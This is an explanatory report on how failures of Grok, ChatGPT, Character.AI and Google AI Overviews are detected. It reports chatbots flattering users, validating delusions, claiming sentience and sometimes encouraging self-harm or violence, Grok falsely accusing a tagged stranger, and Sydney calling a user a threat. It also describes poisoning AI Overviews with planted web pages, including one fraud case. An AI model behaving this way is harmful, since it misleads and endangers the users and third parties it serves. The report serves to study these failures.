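A public reply can harm someone who took no part in the exchange. During the July failure, Grok claimed to identify a woman in a video screenshot. It tagged an X account as hers and accused the account's owner of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) found what appeared to be the same video on TikTok from 2021, four years before the floods. The tagged account appeared unrelated to the woman.

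Someone whom Grok tags has a chance to find out what it said about them, because a tag normally notifies the account's owner, who can answer in the same thread. But the tag also directs angry readers to the account. A person whom Grok names without tagging may learn of the post much later or not at all.

Public figures have more means of responding. Maginative reports that Poland turned to the European Commission, which enforces EU platform law, after Grok made offensive comments about Polish politicians, and that Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdoğan. Private individuals, including those whose photographs other users had Grok alter in the winter of 2025–26, have no such powers.

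### How many people see a reply

These cases all drew large audiences. To find out how people normally use Grok, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected a random sample of its replies between 7 March and 28 May 2025 for their paper *Asking Grok*. They requested posts from X minute by minute because the platform limits how many it returns per search. Matching each reply to its prompt gave 169,137 pairs. A language model then classified the purpose of each prompt, and two research assistants checked a sample of 500.

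About 37% of the prompts asked Grok for information, 17.8% asked it to verify something, 12.5% asked for a view or an argument in a debate, and 9.9% were jokes. Only 0.4% were harassment, so people who set out to misuse Grok are a small minority. But 0.4% of this sample is almost 700 prompts, and some of the jokes may have been provocations.

The median reply received 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. An impression is one display of the post on a screen, and the person who asked may have opened the thread several times, so fewer than 44 people may have seen the reply. Bobek and colleagues attribute the small audiences partly to the fact that nearly 80% of prompts were replies within existing threads, where casual readers seldom look.

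Grok's replies in GrokSet received an average of 38.8 likes each. But a few viral threads can raise an average without affecting the median, and Migliarini and colleagues say that their sampling may favour busy or controversial conversations. A more useful comparison is within threads, where Grok received about 8% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people replying in the same conversation. The gap in replies matters for detection because other users would normally point out a mistake by replying.

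With an audience of 44, the chance that someone draws attention to a failure depends heavily on the kind of failure. At the 0.1% chance per viewer assumed earlier, a wrong date has only about a 4% chance of being reported. If a reply is so offensive that each viewer has a 2% chance of sharing it in protest, the chance that at least one does is 59%. These probabilities are only illustrative, but shocking replies are easier to recognise as failures because readers need no special knowledge to identify praise of Hitler.

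A fault in the system prompt is even easier to notice because it appears in many threads at once. Suppose 100 replies show the same fault to 44 viewers each, and each viewer has only a 0.1% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is then almost 99%. This helps explain why the May failure became public within hours. The same odd subject kept appearing in replies to unrelated questions, and people could compare examples.

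### Ordinary errors

The most common use of Grok that can go wrong without shocking anyone is fact-checking. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied about 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks, made on X between February and September 2025 to Grok and to a rival bot from the search company Perplexity. They amounted to 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. (The 17.8% in the other study covers all languages and uses a broader definition.)

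On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with professional fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, significantly more often than with either bot. Versions of Grok accessed through the API did better than the bot on X and did not differ significantly from the professionals.

A revised version of the study from September 2026 is more favorable to Grok. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports the revised result for 188 posts that three hired fact-checkers had rated. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). Neither version gives an error rate, because Grok and a professional may disagree about a partly true post on which two professionals would also differ.

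Disagreements between the two bots do, however, give a rough minimum for their error rates. Where both had rated the same post, one called it true and the other false in 13.6% of cases. If they were judging the same claim, at least one was wrong each time, so their error rates on these posts add up to at least 13.6%, an average of at least 6.8% each. Posts that people submitted to both bots may have been unusually contentious, but if the same average applied to all requests, the bots would have given more than 100,000 plainly wrong verdicts in eight months, dozens of times the total number of incidents in the AIID.

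In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that the bots' fact-checks changed people's beliefs roughly as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. On average, the bots made beliefs more accurate, but their wrong verdicts presumably persuade people too.

Readers often have little to check an answer against. Wack and Warren examined verification requests from January and February 2026 and found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

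The problem is more serious during wars, because people want answers before reliable ones exist. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of that conflict and found inaccurate and contradictory verifications by Grok. More than a year later, ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that in the 2026 Middle East conflict Grok sometimes still failed to recognise manipulated material, but in other cases gave accurate answers and cited professional fact-checkers. The replies were public, so both organisations could find these errors by searching for them, which is different from a crowd noticing them unprompted.

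### Community Notes as a check

X's Community Notes system lets volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading. X displays a note once contributors with different rating histories agree that it is helpful. If these notes often appeared where people consult Grok, a reader who got a wrong answer from Grok might see a better one nearby.

Bobek and colleagues looked up the 69,157 posts that people had asked Grok about and found that only 4.9% had received a Community Note of any kind. Among posts that users had asked Grok to verify, 10% had a note, but only 2.2% had one that raters had found helpful. The median time from a post's publication to its first helpful note was 21 hours, and for 85.7% of the posts that eventually had a helpful note, someone had asked Grok before it appeared.

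The newer data from Wack and Warren show much the same. Of 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify, 84.4% had no note and 3.3% displayed one. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, but Grok typically answered within a minute.

These figures all concern the posts that people asked about, and neither study measured how often notes appear on Grok's own replies. The closest evidence comes from Wack and Warren, who found a displayed note on one of the 5,384 replies that users had asked Grok to verify. If notes are as rare on Grok's replies, hardly any of its mistakes receive one.

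The rules create another gap because X displays notes that call a post misleading but not notes that confirm a post is accurate. If Grok rates a true post as false, a volunteer can write a note defending the post, but other readers will not see it. Contributors had written 2,981 such notes on the posts in the study, and X displayed none of them. Grok rated as true about half of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict, so doubts about true posts are not rare.

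Grok may be weakening this check. A working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, described by Indicator, compared Community Notes activity with its earlier trend. Requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch. Renault and colleagues saw a similar decline but do not claim that Grok caused it.

AI systems also write a growing share of the notes. According to Indicator, their share of helpful notes rose from 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January 2026. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) cites a report that eight bots write half of all notes. Human raters still influence which notes appear, but the corrections may increasingly depend on the same kind of technology that produced the errors.

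A note can also spread without passing this process. Columbia Journalism Review describes an incorrect draft that cast doubt on MSNBC's footage of a protest in October 2025. X never approved it for display, but screenshots circulated, and Senator Ted Cruz based a tweet on it that he later deleted. That mistake came to light because it reached a senator and involved a national broadcaster. News outlets report a Grok reply praising Hitler the same day, but a wrong date in a reply deep in a thread, with 44 impressions, can stay there indefinitely.

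## Private chat apps

The user is normally the only reader of a private chat, whereas a stranger who knows better may spot an error in even an obscure public reply by Grok. Hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT and similar apps for advice on health, work and relationships, often over many months, and some talk to invented characters on companion apps such as Character.AI. The public has learned about failures in these apps indirectly, through lawsuits by bereaved families, chat logs that users gave to researchers, and sharing features that exposed conversations users thought were private. When an update made ChatGPT worse for everyone at once in April 2025, users noticed within days.

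### Why the harm builds up

In a private chat, a conversation can do harm even though each reply may look harmless, whereas a public bot can do damage in a single reply. Suppose someone suspects that a colleague is following them home and mentions it to a chatbot. The chatbot takes the worry seriously and asks for details, then points out a pattern in what the user supplies. The details and the pattern become part of the text the model uses to generate its next reply. Nobody else is there to offer an innocent explanation, such as that the colleague lives on the same street.

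Small pushes in one direction can add up to a large change. Suppose the user starts 5% sure of the suspicion, and each exchange raises the odds by 2%. After 200 exchanges, the user is about 73% sure. If a sceptical friend stepped in after every 20 exchanges and halved the odds each time, the user would end up less than 1% sure. Real people do not revise their beliefs this mechanically, but the example shows how much one person who disagrees can matter. The user's mistake is to count each agreement as new evidence when the model is mostly repeating what the user told it.

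A new chat does not always give the user a fresh opinion, because the app may store information from earlier chats. This can increase sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should not. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles, stored summaries of a user, often made models more agreeable. Llama 4 Scout was an exception, possibly because it is bad at writing such profiles.

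*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) separated the effect of personal information from that of conversation length. A user profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by 0.3 to 21 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed what the user was like raised it in 13 of the 14, by up to 10.5 points, compared with conversation about science and technology. But 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of analytical conversation with nothing personal in it lowered the rate by an average of 1.45 points. The study tested only this one length, but it suggests that long chats are risky mainly because of what people disclose in them.

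The user may also like the harmful answer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, found that users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to undermine their judgement. Someone who wants to hear that an estranged sister is entirely to blame will probably be pleased with that answer, whereas the sister's friends might object if it appeared on X.

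### User approval as a training signal

A preference for agreeable answers becomes a bigger problem when the developer trains on it. Developers train chat models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's signals include whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The model's behavior depends on the relative weights of these signals.

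Imagine a user with a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the developer's main signal and 0.6 on user approval. A flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the total scores are

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.6w = 0.8 − 0.2w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The honest reply wins if w is below 0.4, and the flattering one wins if w is above it. Moving w from 0.35 to 0.45 would therefore reverse what the model learns, even though both signals measure exactly what they did before. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account does not give the real weights.)

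Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

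Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account, was surprised that the company had apparently not used the thumbs data this way before, since it had collected them for years. OpenAI's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes such feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so the new element may have been a separate reward signal rather than the use of the data. OpenAI also concedes there that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about an answer when they read it, and hardly anyone will go back to change the rating if the advice turns out badly three months later.

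### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it. Offline evaluations, in which the model answers fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new model and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of other users. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the test measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. A model that has learned to please users will do well on such a test.

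OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model before launch. Some of them said this one felt slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and several were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its required pre-launch tests measured it. The company chose to rely on good metrics over a few people's impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

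The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted screenshots of absurd praise, including one in which ChatGPT admired a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear to the company that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began returning all users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

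OpenAI said that besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. These effects are more worrying than the flattery, which was the part people laughed about. The company admitted it had not paid enough attention to how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and hold back a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B results were good.

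### Why people noticed the update

The first correction came only three days after the rollout began. One reason it came so quickly was that ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so if one in a million posted a screenshot, there would be 500 screenshots. Users could also compare the replies with those of the less flattering ChatGPT they had talked to the week before. When they saw strangers getting the same gushing replies, they could tell that the product had changed and that the flattery wasn't specific to their own conversation.

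Users also had less reason to be embarrassed about posting these replies. Someone whose joke business plan wins extravagant praise can share the reply without losing anything, and may get some attention for it. Someone who has been telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts for months risks far more by posting the conversation, and has no sudden change in its replies to point to.

The provider can also miss a slow harm because it may barely change the average. If an update raised the share of sycophantic replies from 10% to 20% for everybody, the overall share would rise by ten percentage points, which would be hard to overlook if the company measured it. If the share instead drifted from 10% to 90% for one user in 100,000 and stayed the same for everyone else, the overall share would rise by only 0.0008 points. On a service with 500 million users, that would affect 5,000 people.

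The rollback could not fix such cases because it restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, and most of the early lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health involve some version of that model. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, brought the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI. He died on 11 April 2025, almost two weeks before the faulty update.

### Deaths and delusions that reached the courts

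Matthew and Maria Raine learned of their son Adam's conversations with ChatGPT from his phone after his death. They sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their law firm, Edelson (2026), alleges that over several months GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI answered in November that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said Adam had told ChatGPT he had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he first used it.

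The two descriptions of the chats are compatible. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still, in the messages between, encourage a teenager to rely on the chatbot instead of his parents. The logs can show what ChatGPT wrote but not whether Adam would have lived without it, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

In an earlier case, Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in 2024 after what Fortune (2026) describes as sexualised conversations with a Character.AI chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) recounts that the court treated the chatbot as a product in a preliminary ruling, which allowed her to argue that its design was defective. In January 2026, the two companies agreed in principle to settle this and several other families'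 suits. They did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. The agreement meant that the family avoided a trial and the court did not decide what role the chatbot had played.

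On 6 November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old. Four of the seven had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reports that the suits accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. The three survivors, Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin, say that ChatGPT caused them to develop delusional disorders.

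The lawyers then asked for a single judge to hear these cases and the Raines'. In their petition, which accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), they argue that the same features of GPT-4o caused harm in all eight cases: a memory that accumulated intimate details, a show of human-like empathy, flattery, and availability at any hour. These are allegations, but they closely match the reasons to expect harm to build up in private chats. In February 2026 the court granted the request, which by then covered 12 cases.

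Private chats can also harm people who take no part in them. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her heirs are suing OpenAI and Microsoft, and allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her, according to Fortune (2025). Parts of the conversations were public before the deaths because Soelberg had posted hours of video of himself scrolling through them, but Adams's heirs say that OpenAI has refused to give them the complete history. A third party in a case like this has no access to the chat that endangers her, and it seems her family cannot easily get access after her death.

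Soelberg's own estate has sued separately in federal court. The judge refused OpenAI's request to halt that case while the state proceedings continued, reasoning that what OpenAI knew about the risk of harm to others might differ from what it knew about self-harm, the Daily Journal reports. His ruling addressed only which court should hear the dispute and did not decide who was at fault.

A reader may learn little from a single reply, as one of the later cases shows. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) allege that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*) that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came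 up 32 times in three sessions. Anyone who read one of those messages by itself might have taken it for help with homework. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports that Lebanese security forces examined the boy's devices, but the family heard nothing for three months. They sued in October, almost six months after his death.

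By 1 December 2026, the coordinated group had grown to 33 cases, now before Judge Ethan Schulman. In July, when there were about two dozen, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more, and Swift (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes one of the newer plaintiffs in these and related suits, a man with bipolar disorder who says that ChatGPT encouraged his mania before he attempted suicide. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families argue, or a service, as OpenAI argues. If it is a service, the stricter standards of product liability law would not apply.

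Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims about its products, especially to parents. To prove this, a state would have to compare what OpenAI told the public with what it knew, which may be easier than proving why a particular person died.

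No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths or delusions. The number of suits is a poor guide to the number of people harmed. Seven were filed on one day because two organisations had prepared them together, and the same lawyers were already investigating dozens of other potential claims. Someone who lost a job or a marriage during a delusion and then recovered may never sue.

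### Studies of the conversations themselves

Some researchers study the problem by collecting the complete logs of people who say a chatbot harmed them, while others look for signs of trouble in large samples of ordinary conversations.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, obtained the logs of 19 such people, many of them from a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of more than 20,000 messages per person, but half of the conversations had no more than 14 messages. Each person's history thus consisted of a few very long conversations and many short ones, and a reviewer who opened one at random would probably have picked a short one.

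A language model labelled every message for 28 kinds of content. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages and claimed grand significance for the user or their ideas in 37.5%, for instance by describing a thought as the kind of intellectual property that becomes worth billions. Some form of sycophancy appeared in more than 70% of chatbot messages according to one passage and more than 80% according to another, perhaps because one figure averages over participants. The automatic labels agreed with the researchers' majority judgement 77.9% of the time in a sample, so all these percentages are approximate.

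Conversations tended to continue for more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest, and over 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Such talk may keep people engaged, or people who are already deeply engaged may be the ones who start it. The logs are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Moore and colleagues checked by hand every message the software had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed that 69 were about suicide or self-harm. The chatbot acknowledged the user's pain after 66.2% of these, but discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after only 56.4%. After 9.9%, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. It did worse with the 82 messages about harming others, discouraging violence after only 16.7%. The paper gives two figures for how often it encouraged violence, 17% and 33%.

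These rates describe 19 people whose chats had already gone badly wrong. The researchers excluded logs that showed no delusions and had no comparison group of contented users, so sycophancy might be nearly as common in harmless conversations. The logs show what share of messages in delusional conversations are sycophantic, but judging how dangerous sycophancy is would require knowing what share of sycophantic conversations lead to delusions.

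In the study, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, and newer models might behave better. *DelusionEval* (2026) took transcripts from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, cut them off at 677 points and had current models write the next reply. The models still showed behaviour characteristic of such spirals. However, the users in these transcripts were responding to an older chatbot, so the test shows how a new model would continue a spiral already under way. A model that did badly might still be less likely than the older chatbot to start one.

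*Who's in Charge?* covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025, which software classified without showing researchers the text. The study looked for three ways an AI system might reduce someone's autonomy, which were distorting their beliefs about reality, distorting their value judgements, and leading them to act against their own values. It found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. It found signs that beliefs had been distorted in 0.048%, and signs that users had been led to act against their own values in 0.018%. It detected no case in which a value judgement had clearly been distorted. About one in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user.

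Even these tiny percentages can represent many people. By the paper's calculation, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. The rate per person is harder to work out. If actual distortions were spread evenly, someone who had 500 conversations a year would have a 21% chance of at least one. But a small number of vulnerable people probably account for many of the cases, which would make the share of users affected lower. If each conversation was judged separately, the study also could not have detected a belief that grew a little in each of 200 conversations.

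There is less evidence on dependence. The OpenAI post cited earlier for its self-harm estimate also reported that about 0.15% of weekly users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares would be roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The figures do not measure how many were unwell before they started using ChatGPT. Outsiders cannot repeat the count because only OpenAI has the conversations.

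### Chats that became public

More people can often read a private chat than the user imagines. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. In 2025, features that let people share chats had made some of them readable by anyone.

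ChatGPT users can create a link to a conversation and send it to a friend. For a time in 2025, the window for creating the link had a checkbox that let search engines find the chat. At the end of July, Fast Company reported that thousands of these conversations were turning up in Google, including some about trauma, addiction and relationships. Users had ticked the box themselves, but many had evidently not understood what it did. OpenAI quickly removed the option, and its head of security called it a short-lived experiment that made accidental sharing too easy. By then other people had made copies. 404 Media found that one researcher had collected almost 100,000 of the conversations.

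In August 2025, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations that users of Grok's chat app had shared. Pressing the share button made a chat public by default, with no checkbox to opt in and no warning that search engines could find it. The indexed pages included medical and psychological questions and at least one password.

Meta's AI app, launched in April 2025, had a "Discover" feed in which users could read one another's conversations with the chatbot. Meta said that nothing appeared there unless the user chose to post it. By June, journalists were finding home addresses, medical complaints and legal troubles in the feed, often under accounts that could be traced to a real name. Many of these users seemed unaware that they had published anything. Meta later added a clearer warning.

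The chatbots' answers in these cases may have been good. The harm came from the change of audience, and journalists could easily find it by searching. Most of the harm fell on the people who had typed the questions, but some of them had also included details about others. TechCrunch found that a user of Meta's app had asked for help with a character reference for an employee in legal trouble and had given the full name of the employee, who had no reason to look for it there.

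## Answers in search engines

People who open ChatGPT have chosen to ask an AI system something, but Google makes that choice for its users by placing an AI Overview above the ordinary links on many searches. Some readers may not realise that a model wrote it. Google says more than 2 billion people now encounter these summaries, so an error can reach a huge number of people. However, each person sees it in a separate search, and they have no shared thread where they could discuss it.

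### From query to summary

Google's system first decides whether a query should get an AI answer, called an AI Overview. The company says it holds back on sensitive or fast-changing topics, but it does not publish the criteria. If the query qualifies, the search engine retrieves web pages, a version of Google's Gemini model summarizes them, and the summary appears with links to the pages. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes this design as central to Google's argument that AI Overviews generally don't hallucinate in the way other AI products do.

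Errors can enter at every step, beginning with the query, which may assume something false. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026), a risk assessment by an American non-profit that reviews technology for children, included questions about events that never happened. AI Overviews rejected the false premise only about half the time. When a tester asked about a nonexistent Supreme Court ruling "last Thursday" on student data privacy, the answer described a unanimous decision and named a defendant.

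The next risk is that an answer relies on a poor source. Xu and colleagues scored websites for credibility on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI Overviews' sources averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results. But the top three ordinary links, which people are most likely to read, scored slightly higher than the AI Overviews' sources.

A single unreliable page can be enough to make an AI search summary wrong. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI Overview that named Jake Paul the winner of his December 2025 boxing match against Anthony Joshua hours before the fight. Of the several pages it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account made that claim. Someone who saw the post on Facebook could have checked what kind of account it came from, but the summary repeated the claim without that context.

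People can also plant false sources. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, describes an experiment by Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast co-host. He published a blog post that ranked him first among tech journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a championship he had invented. A day later, Google's answer put him at the top of its list and cited his victory.

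Google replied that its systems block the overwhelming majority of spam and that most such examples are searches nobody would really make. That is fair for Germain's post about hot dogs, which succeeded partly because hardly anyone else had written on the subject. But hardly anyone has written about most private individuals either, and people do look them up. According to the FBI, an Oregon man used manipulated AI Overviews to convince women that he was an NFL player. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reports that the man and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of victims.

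Coverage of an earlier AI failure can also become a source for a search engine's answers. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot, internally named Sydney, to its search engine Bing. In a long conversation, Sydney told the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft soon limited conversations to five turns. This failure happened in chat, but Sydney could also search the web and find what people had written about it. When Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published Sydney's confidential instructions, asked what it knew about him, it found his posts and called him a threat. Grok's search for its own surname in 2025 failed in much the same way.

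The model may misread a page even when it has found the right one. Google's system found the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but stated that there was no record of his induction. Asked about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, it found a suitable tourism site but named the wrong river, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. A summary can also combine true facts about different people or companies into a false statement about one of them. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) calls this entity conflation. Better sources would not prevent it, because the sources are already accurate.

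Finally, the summary may contain claims that its links do not support. Xu and colleagues used a language model to split 7,491 AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the full text of the cited pages. The pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. The total of 11% is probably too high, because the researchers could not read social media pages and because weather figures had often changed by the time they collected the pages. If every doubtful claim in a summary that cited social media were correct, the total would fall to about 5.3%.

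### One answer at the top of the page

Ordinary search results let readers choose among sources, with some help from a site's name or appearance. An AI Overview gives them one answer in an even, confident tone. BMJ's *Invisible prescribers* (2025) argues that such summaries have turned search engines from tools of discovery into "voices of authority". On contested questions, the answer may take a side. When Grossman and colleagues asked Google 1,000 debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming, a third of the AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no.

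Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and read in the AI Overview that there were no credible reports of his death. Directly underneath was a Daily Mail headline about the death. Punwasi noticed the error because he had come from a news story about it. Most people who search know less about their subject beforehand. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (2026), an article by Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam on new Australian research, opens with the example of someone who overhears a rumour about "15-minute cities", an idea in urban planning, and looks it up because they know nothing about it.

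Few readers check an AI summary against its sources. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits when they saw an AI summary, compared with 15% when they didn't. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. Suppose 1,000 people see a summary with eight links, one of which contradicts it. About ten of them will open a link, and perhaps one or two will open the one that contradicts the summary.

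Those one or two people would also have trouble proving what they saw. Grossman and colleagues ran the same queries twice and compared the lists of sources, using a measure that is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Ordinary results scored 0.86 and AI Overviews 0.69. After a trivial edit to the query, such as changing "what is" to "what's", the score for AI Overviews fell to 0.49. The more the sources changed, the more the text tended to change. Common Sense Media found that 43% of repeated, identical history questions produced answers that differed materially, for example in accuracy or depth. A teacher who runs the same search as a pupil therefore can't be sure of seeing what the pupil read.

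### The Oumi analysis

In April 2026, The New York Times published the best-known estimate of how often AI Overviews are wrong. It had commissioned the analysis from Oumi, an AI start-up. Oumi used 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test made up of short factual questions with known answers. The Times reported that 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to the more capable Gemini 3.

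*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews. Oumi's software typed each question into Google, tried again if no overview appeared, and saved the overview with the passages it linked to. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared each overview's answer with the known answer. A second model, which Oumi had built to detect hallucinations, checked whether the linked passages supported each claim.

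The newer system did worse on this second test. The Times reported that 37% of correct answers in October contained something their links did not fully support, and that the share had risen to 56% by February. In Webb's own figures, those percentages are shares of all the answers, including wrong ones. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. The figures come from only the 158 questions for which Oumi had usable answers in both rounds, so each could easily be off by eight percentage points, though a rise of this size is unlikely to be chance. In the larger February sample of 1,609 answers, 39% were both correct and fully supported.

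One unsupported detail is enough for an otherwise good answer to count as "not fully supported". Oumi also checked claims only against the passages that Google's links pointed to, so a fact from elsewhere on the same page would have counted as unsupported. This may partly explain why Oumi found support for 67% of claims, while Xu and colleagues, who used whole pages, found it for 89%. The two studies also used very different questions.

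Google said the analysis had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not reflect what people search for. The objection about mistakes seems minor. Google has its own corrected version of the test, with about a quarter of the questions, and Webb points out that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points.

The second objection is much stronger. OpenAI selected questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so SimpleQA is harder than a random set of factual questions. Its questions are about facts like the year Bob Marley's house became a museum (1986, although Google answered 1987). Many real searches are for a particular website or product, and others have no single correct answer. OpenAI also designed SimpleQA for models without web access, so the test is easier for an AI Overview, which can look up the answers.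 The 9% rate therefore applies to one kind of question, and the rate for ordinary searches might be higher or lower.

Oumi also did not test whether people would have done better with ordinary links, as The Decoder points out. Web pages contain errors too. The Wikipedia page that Google cited for the Marley museum gave both years.

### Errors per hour

The Times combined Oumi's error rate with Google's figure of more than 5 trillion searches a year and arrived at tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The calculation is

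errors per hour = (searches per year ÷ 8,760) × a × e

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, a is the share of searches that display an AI answer, and e is the share of those answers that are wrong. Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour. TechSpot gives a figure of 57 million errors an hour, which is what the formula produces if every search displays an AI answer and 10% of them are wrong. Chandler assumes that half of searches do and uses an error rate of 9%, which comes to 225 billion errors a year, or about 26 million an hour.

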